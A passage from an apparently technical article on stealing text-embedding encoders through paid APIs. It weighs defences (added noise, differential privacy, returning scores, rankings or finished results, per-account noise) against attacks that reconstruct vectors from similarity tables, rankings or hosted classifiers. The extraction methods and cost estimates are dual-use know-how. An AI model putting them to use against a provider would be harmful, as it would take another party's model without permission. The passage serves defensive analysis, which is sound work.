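Noise limits how much of a text an attacker can recover from a single stolen vector, and more training can't raise that limit. The attacker can learn from millions of other texts how best to read a noisy vector, but still won't know what noise was added to the stolen one. In this case, noise can hinder an attacker more than a customer because both have to work from the same single vector and the customer needs less information from it.

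The copier wants to reproduce the encoder, which is the same for every query, so each reply adds information about it. At $\sigma = 0.1$, 50,000 replies can carry up to 3.4 million bits in total. The copier also knows every input and needs only the average relation between inputs and vectors, which it can recover from many queries despite the noise.

### What differential privacy promises

Some defences come with a formal guarantee called local differential privacy. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, set out the definition. A randomised procedure $M$ turns an input into an output, and for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any set of outputs $O$ it must satisfy

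$$\Pr[M(x)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O]$$

The privacy guarantee uses $\varepsilon$ to limit how much more likely any output can be under one text than under another. Suppose an attacker thinks two texts are equally likely to have produced a vector. With $\varepsilon = 1$, seeing the vector can't make the attacker more than 73% sure of either text. With $\varepsilon = 10$, one text can be up to 22,000 times as likely as the other to produce that vector, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

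An embedding that hid the difference between a cooking recipe and a medical record would be useless for search, so a weaker version multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the distance between the two embeddings. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is 2.7 for embeddings 0.1 apart and over a million for embeddings at right angles. This hides small differences in wording but leaves the topic visible.

A common way to keep this weaker promise is to add noise $z$ with a probability density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\lVert z\rVert}$. The density falls with distance, but the amount of space at distance $r$ grows as $r^{n-1}$ in $n$ dimensions. The length of the noise therefore follows $r^{n-1}e^{-\varepsilon r}$, which has an average of

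$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 10$, the noise has an average length of 0.2 in two dimensions and 77 in 768, while the embedding's length stays at one. The noise has to cover every direction in which two texts might differ, and each extra dimension adds another direction. A relaxed definition of privacy, which tolerates a small chance of failure, allows Gaussian noise of a fixed size per coordinate, but its total length still grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Tang, Jiang and Niu tested that version too, and customers got 52.5% to 63% accuracy.

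Tsai and colleagues reduce the damage to customers' results by adding more noise to the coordinates that reveal a chosen kind of secret, such as names, and less to the others. On one set of sentence pairs with $\varepsilon = 10$, their method cut Vec2Text's success at recovering sensitive words from 60.1% to 19.3%, while uniform noise cut it to 22.3%. The customers' score fell from 74.3 to 65.3 with their method and to 60.7 with uniform noise. Uniform noise was less effective against a much simpler attack that only predicts which words are present, reducing its success from 53.2% to 32.7%. Testing against Vec2Text alone may therefore overstate the protection.

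These values of $\varepsilon$ don't apply to vectors of length one. At $\varepsilon = 40$, the formula gives noise with a length of about 19, but a search score in the same study barely changed, from 33.56 to 33.50. The vectors or the noise must have been on a different scale.

None of this protects the encoder. The inequality compares two inputs to the same procedure, and it holds even if the attacker knows the whole procedure, including the encoder's weights. A company could publish its encoder, and the guarantee would still hold for each customer who adds noise before sharing a vector. Someone copying the encoder chooses the inputs, so there is no secret input to protect, and zero-centred noise still averages out over repeated queries. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger noise, so copying takes more queries, but the definition doesn't guarantee any minimum number.

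### Which attack did the test use?

A provider who reads that noise of 0.01 "protects embeddings" has to check which attack was tested. BLEU scores, recovered names and values of $\varepsilon$ relate to how well the noise hides the text behind a vector. Testing whether the noise also prevents someone from copying the encoder requires training a surrogate encoder on the noisy vectors.

If noise fails to stop an attacker from copying the encoder, it can also protect texts less well against inversion. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, all the inversion attacks it compares need either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. An attacker could train a surrogate encoder on a noisy service's replies and use it to get nearly clean vectors for any text. Nobody seems to have tested copying and inversion together, but a provider who adds noise to protect customers'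 texts should assume that the attacker already has a good copy of the encoder.

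## What could an encoder service return instead of a full vector?

Label-only output protects a classifier because many customers never use the scores it withholds. To do something similar, an encoder service would have to keep the vector on its own server and return only something computed from it. It could return similarity scores between a customer's texts, a similarity ranking without the scores, or the finished result of a search or classification. Scores hide almost nothing, and rankings hide more, though it isn't clear how much. Finished results hide the most, but customers who get only those can build far less.

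### Similarity scores

An encoder service could take a batch of texts and return a table with the dot product of every pair of their vectors. The customer could use this table to find duplicates, group similar documents or rank search results. But a complete table also reveals the vectors themselves, except for the orientation of the whole set.

Take three texts, A, B and C, whose vectors have only two coordinates. The service returns this table:

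| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | −2 | 1 | 2 |

The diagonal gives the squared lengths, so A has length 2 and the copier can place it at (2, 0). If B is at $(x, y)$, its product with A is $2x$, which must equal 2, so $x = 1$. Its squared length is $1 + y^2$, which must equal 5, so $y$ is 2 or −2, and the copier picks 2. For C, the product with A gives $2x = -2$, so $x = -1$, and the product with B gives $-1 + 2y = 1$, so $y = 1$. The service's real vectors might be (0, 2), (−2, 1) and (−1, −1), which is the same arrangement after a quarter turn.

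Classical multidimensional scaling does this for any number of points. Put the $n$ vectors in the columns of a matrix $X$, so that the table is $G = X^T X$. If $Q$ holds the eigenvectors of $G$ and $\Lambda$ its eigenvalues, then

$$\hat{X} = \Lambda^{1/2} Q^T$$

has the same table. Every other solution with the same number of dimensions is $R\hat{X}$, where $R$ is a rotation or reflection. Returning distances would hide little more. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, give the conversion from a table $D$ of squared distances, which is $G = -\frac{1}{2}VDV$. Here $V$ is a matrix that shifts the points so that they are centred on zero.

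A copier can use the rotated vectors just as well without knowing the rotation. A classifier trained on them learns rotated weights, and since $(Rw)\cdot(Rv) = w \cdot v$, it gives the same scores as one trained on the original vectors. A search tool compares inner products, which rotation doesn't change.

The copier doesn't need the scores for all 1.25 billion pairs of 50,000 texts. Once it has reconstructed the vectors of 512 suitably varied texts, it can get the 512 scores of a new text against them and solve 512 linear equations for the new text's 512 coordinates. If the service rounds the scores or adds noise, the copier can use more than 512 reference texts so that the errors average out.

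If the provider charged for each score, it would probably drive away search customers before it deterred copying. A customer who searches a million documents needs a million scores per search, while the copier needs 512 per text.

### Encoders trained on another encoder's scores

A copier can also skip the reconstruction and train a surrogate encoder until its table of scores matches the service's. *CLIP-RD* (2026) points out that matching similarities leaves the orientation of the new encoder's space undetermined. It adds loss terms to determine the orientation, but a copier could leave those terms out.

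Developers who have a larger encoder's vectors already train smaller encoders on its scores. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) used this method as part of training a 480-million-parameter model. The method would suit a copier because, according to the paper, the two encoders can have vectors of different lengths and the method needs no access to the larger one's internal design.

*Luxical* (2025), a report by DatologyAI, comes closest to copying an encoder from similarity scores alone. It trained a small, fast text encoder to imitate a larger one, using 50 million web documents in batches of 3,072. For each document, the training software turned the larger encoder's similarities to the rest of the batch into a probability distribution, did the same for the small encoder, and reduced the difference between the two. The small encoder never had to reproduce the larger encoder's coordinates, and its vectors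 had 192 numbers where the larger encoder's had 256.

To test the result, the team cut 50,000 documents in half and searched for each half's partner among the other 99,999 halves. The small encoder did far worse than its teacher when only the top result counted, but it came much closer to the large encoders when the partner could appear anywhere in a longer list. The small encoder mostly counts short word sequences and has little information about their order, so part of the shortfall must come from its design, and a copier would use a better network.

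Taheri, Heydari and Rasooli (2026), in *Yalda-Embedding*, measured how much training on another encoder's scores adds to ordinary training. They began with a public encoder that averaged 0.471 on eight Persian search tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training it on about a million matching pairs of queries and documents raised the average only to 0.481. When they also trained it to match the scores of an encoder over ten times its size, the average reached 0.549.

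The scores therefore contributed nearly seven times as much as the pairs did alone. The copy still wasn't trained on scores alone, because the pairs supplied a quarter of the weight in the final loss. The paper also doesn't report the larger encoder's results on these tasks, so we don't know how close the copy came to the original. But each batch of 512 pairs used 512 scores per pair, a quarter of the 2,048 numbers in a pair's two vectors, and these scores still transferred a useful share of the larger encoder's skill.

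### What an order gives away

A service could withhold the scores and say only that text A is closer to B than to C. For vectors of length one, this answer means that

$$a \cdot (b - c) > 0$$

so it puts $a$ on one side of a flat boundary halfway between $b$ and $c$. One such answer is a single bit, like a two-class label. With many of them, the boundaries hem $a$ in from all sides.

Ordinal embedding is the problem of reconstructing points from comparisons alone. Since the 1960s, statisticians had conjectured that a complete set of comparisons fixes a large set of points almost exactly, leaving open only their rotation, reflection, position and overall scale. *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proved this. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) extended the result to vectors of length one compared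 by cosine similarity, which is how many text embeddings work. The length and position of these vectors are already fixed, so only rotation and reflection remain open. For points not restricted to length one, *Local Ordinal Embedding* (Terada and Luxburg, 2014) showed that local comparisons are enough in the limit of many points, so a provider may not be able to protect its vectors by ranking only near neighbours.

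The copier doesn't need every comparison either. Among 10,000 texts there are about 500 billion questions of the form "is A closer to B or to C?". Jain and colleagues show that the number of answers needed to predict the rest grows in proportion to

$$d\, n \log n$$

for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. With 10,000 texts and 512 dimensions, this is about 47 million answers, or one question in 10,000, though the true number could be several times larger because the formula leaves out a constant. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019) uses the same quantity as a dividing line: with fewer answers, many different arrangements can fit them all.

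Random errors in the answers can even help the copier. Suppose the service makes more errors when the two distances are close, and gives the right answer with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the difference between the two squared distances. Then $g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same algebra that recovers a logistic regression from its scores. The copier can therefore estimate $g$ from the share of wrong answers, which would be impossible if every answer were correct. Jain and colleagues prove that with enough such answers, a copier who knows the error formula recovers the true arrangement, including its scale.

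A search result contains many comparisons at once. If a service ranks 10,000 documents for one query, it settles about 50 million of them. In 512 dimensions, that many boundaries cut the space into at most about $2^{9200}$ regions, and the ranking identifies the region that contains the query. As with labels and embeddings, these sizes are upper limits:

| Reply to one query | Most bits it can hold |
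|---|---|
| Label, one of ten classes | 3.3 |
| Top ten of 10,000 documents, in order | 133 |
| Top 100 of 10,000 documents, in order | 1,328 |
| All 10,000 documents, in order | about 9,200 |
| Embedding, 512 numbers at 32 bits each | 16,384 |

The full ranking can hold 18 bits per coordinate, more than twice as many as the 8-bit embeddings that companies sell. A top-ten list can hold less than a hundredth as much information as a full-precision embedding.

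### Where the theory stops

These theorems are much weaker in 512 dimensions than they seem, because they describe what happens as the points fill a region of space, and high-dimensional space is almost impossible to fill. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) describes a guarantee in which the error shrinks with the square root of the widest hole between the points. For $n$ random points in a unit cube, that hole is about $n^{-1/d}$ wide. A million points leave a hole of about 0.001 in two dimensions and 0.97 in 512, so the guarantee is practically useless in 512 dimensions. Real embeddings may vary in far fewer than 512 directions, which would help the copier, but the theorems don't cover that case. Jain and colleagues ran their experiments on 64 points in two or eight dimensions.

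The same paper shows that when points form separate groups, a copier may be unable to learn from comparisons how far apart the groups are. For example, colour words might form one small cluster and animal words another, with every colour closer to every other colour than to any animal. Moving the whole animal cluster ten times further away along the line between the two would not change any of the answers.

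If a service sells only rankings, a surrogate that produces the same rankings is a full substitute, whatever its geometry, because customers can't tell the two apart. The gaps in the theory would protect the provider only against a copier who wants the vectors for something else, such as training classifiers.

### Copies trained on ranked lists

The best measurements come from recommender systems, which predict the next item a user will want from the user's earlier choices. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) copied such systems from lists of their top 100 items. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by having a language model act as the shopper and choose from each list. The recommender returned 100 items in order, without scores, and the copier trained a surrogate to rank them in the same order and above random unlisted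 items.

The table shows results with 5,000 sequences of choices. Ranking quality ranges from 0 to 100, and agreement is the share of the original's top ten items that also appear in the copy's top ten.

| Recommender and data | Original's quality | Copy's quality | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM, video games on Steam | 62.5 | 62.5 | 78% |
| NARM, beauty products | 35.6 | 32.2 | 64% |
| SASRec, beauty products | 25.6 | 21.3 | 72% |
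| BERT4Rec, games on Amazon | 38.9 | 26.4 | 51% |

The Steam copy's seemingly perfect result came from an easy test, in which the recommender only had to rank the user's real next item against 100 random ones. Even a copy trained on random sequences of items scored 62.6. Agreement with the original is more informative on Steam, and even the best copy disagreed on about two of every ten items. In these tests the copier also knew the original's network design, and copies with a different design did worse.

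A text encoder is probably harder to copy from lists than a recommender. A copied recommender only has to learn where some tens of thousands of known items belong, because its catalogue is fixed, while a copied encoder has to place texts it has never encountered. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) argues that relative order alone is a sparse signal that loses a lot of information and often produces unstable or overfitted copies.

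For text search, *SentAttack* (2026) trains a surrogate on a search system's top results to help manipulate its rankings. It submits each returned document as a new query, so one query with $K$ results can lead to up to $K^2$ results. But manipulating rankings may not require a surrogate good enough to replace the service. No one seems to have published an experiment that copies a general-purpose text encoder from rankings alone and compares the copy with the original on a broad set of tasks.

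Shortening the list is the most promising change for a provider, because longer lists gave better copies when Zhao and colleagues varied the length from 10 to 200 items, and few people read past the first page or two. They also tried replacing a tenth of each list with random items, which cut agreement on beauty products from 64% to 45% and the copy's quality from 32.2 to 29.3. They describe the harm to the recommender as slight but give no figure for it, and one in ten of a customer's recommendations would be random.

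### Finished answers

A provider can go further and run the customer's whole application. In hosted search, the customer uploads documents and users get back the matching ones. In hosted classification, the customer uploads labelled examples, the provider trains a classifier on their embeddings, and the customer gets back labels. *Embedding Inference Attack* names Semantic Scholar's research tool and OpenEvidence, which searches medical literature, as systems whose users never see the encoder.

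With hosted classification, an encoder provider can return only the label, as a classifier service can.

The customer loses a lot, though. The owner of the traffic-sign photographs could no longer combine the embeddings with the location of each photograph, group the signs that the classifier gets wrong, or try a better classifier than the service's. An online shop couldn't combine text similarity with price and stock levels in its own ranking formula. Neither could reuse the vectors for a new purpose later without paying again, and both would have to give the service their documents or labels.

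A service that returns only search results can still reveal which encoder it uses. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, someone who sees only an unordered set of retrieved documents can identify the encoder, given a list of candidates and access to the same documents. Some of the most revealing queries were strings of random letters. Identifying the encoder doesn't copy it, but if the provider sells the same encoder's vectors elsewhere, the copier can buy them there.

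A copier can also recover comparisons between texts from finished answers. Suppose a hosted classifier lets customers define their own classes. The copier can upload text B as the only example of one class and text C as the only example of another, and a simple classifier will then label text A according to which of the two is closer. With 1,000 such classifiers, the copier gets 1,000 bits about each text, much like an embedding with one bit per coordinate. In hosted search, the copier can upload a collection chosen for this purpose and get the comparisons from the rankings.

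Labels would cost a copier far more than embeddings. Collecting 1,000 labels for each of 50,000 images takes 50 million queries. At the $3.20 per 1,000 that Clarifai charged in 2022, this would cost $160,000, compared with $160 for 50,000 embeddings. The provider could also limit each account to, say, 20 classifiers, which would inconvenience few customers and make this attack far slower. Nobody seems to have tested such a limit, and a copier might manage with fewer labels. Hosted search is harder to limit, because ordinary customers also run many searches and each result reveals more than a label.

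### Degrading only some accounts

The last option is to keep selling full vectors but add noise to those sent to suspicious accounts. This avoids the argument against adding noise for everyone, which assumes that the copier and the customer get equally noisy vectors. The B4B defence of Dubiński and colleagues divides the embedding space into 4,096 regions and counts how many of them each account's queries have reached. The noise rises steeply with the share of regions reached, from a standard deviation of about 0.0002 at 30% to 1 at 80%. On CIFAR10, the defence lowered customer accuracy from 90.41% to 90.24%, and lowered the accuracy of a copy made with 100,000 ImageNet photographs from 68.1% to 12.01%. A copier who split the queries between two accounts reached 39.56%. The service transforms each account's vectors differently, so this copier had to use some queries to align the two sets.

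B4B assumes that customers have narrow interests. In the test, each customer had one task, such as reading house numbers, and reached under 30% of the regions with 50,000 queries. A company that indexes a general news archive or a large shop's catalogue might reach as many regions as someone copying the encoder, and get the same noise. *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) also reports an attack that gets past the counting, the noise and the transformations with little loss in the copy's quality. Caliber, the noise method for classifier scores, also adds noise only for flagged accounts. Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can flag accounts more freely when the penalty is noise rather than a ban, but a customer flagged by mistake would still get noisy scores.
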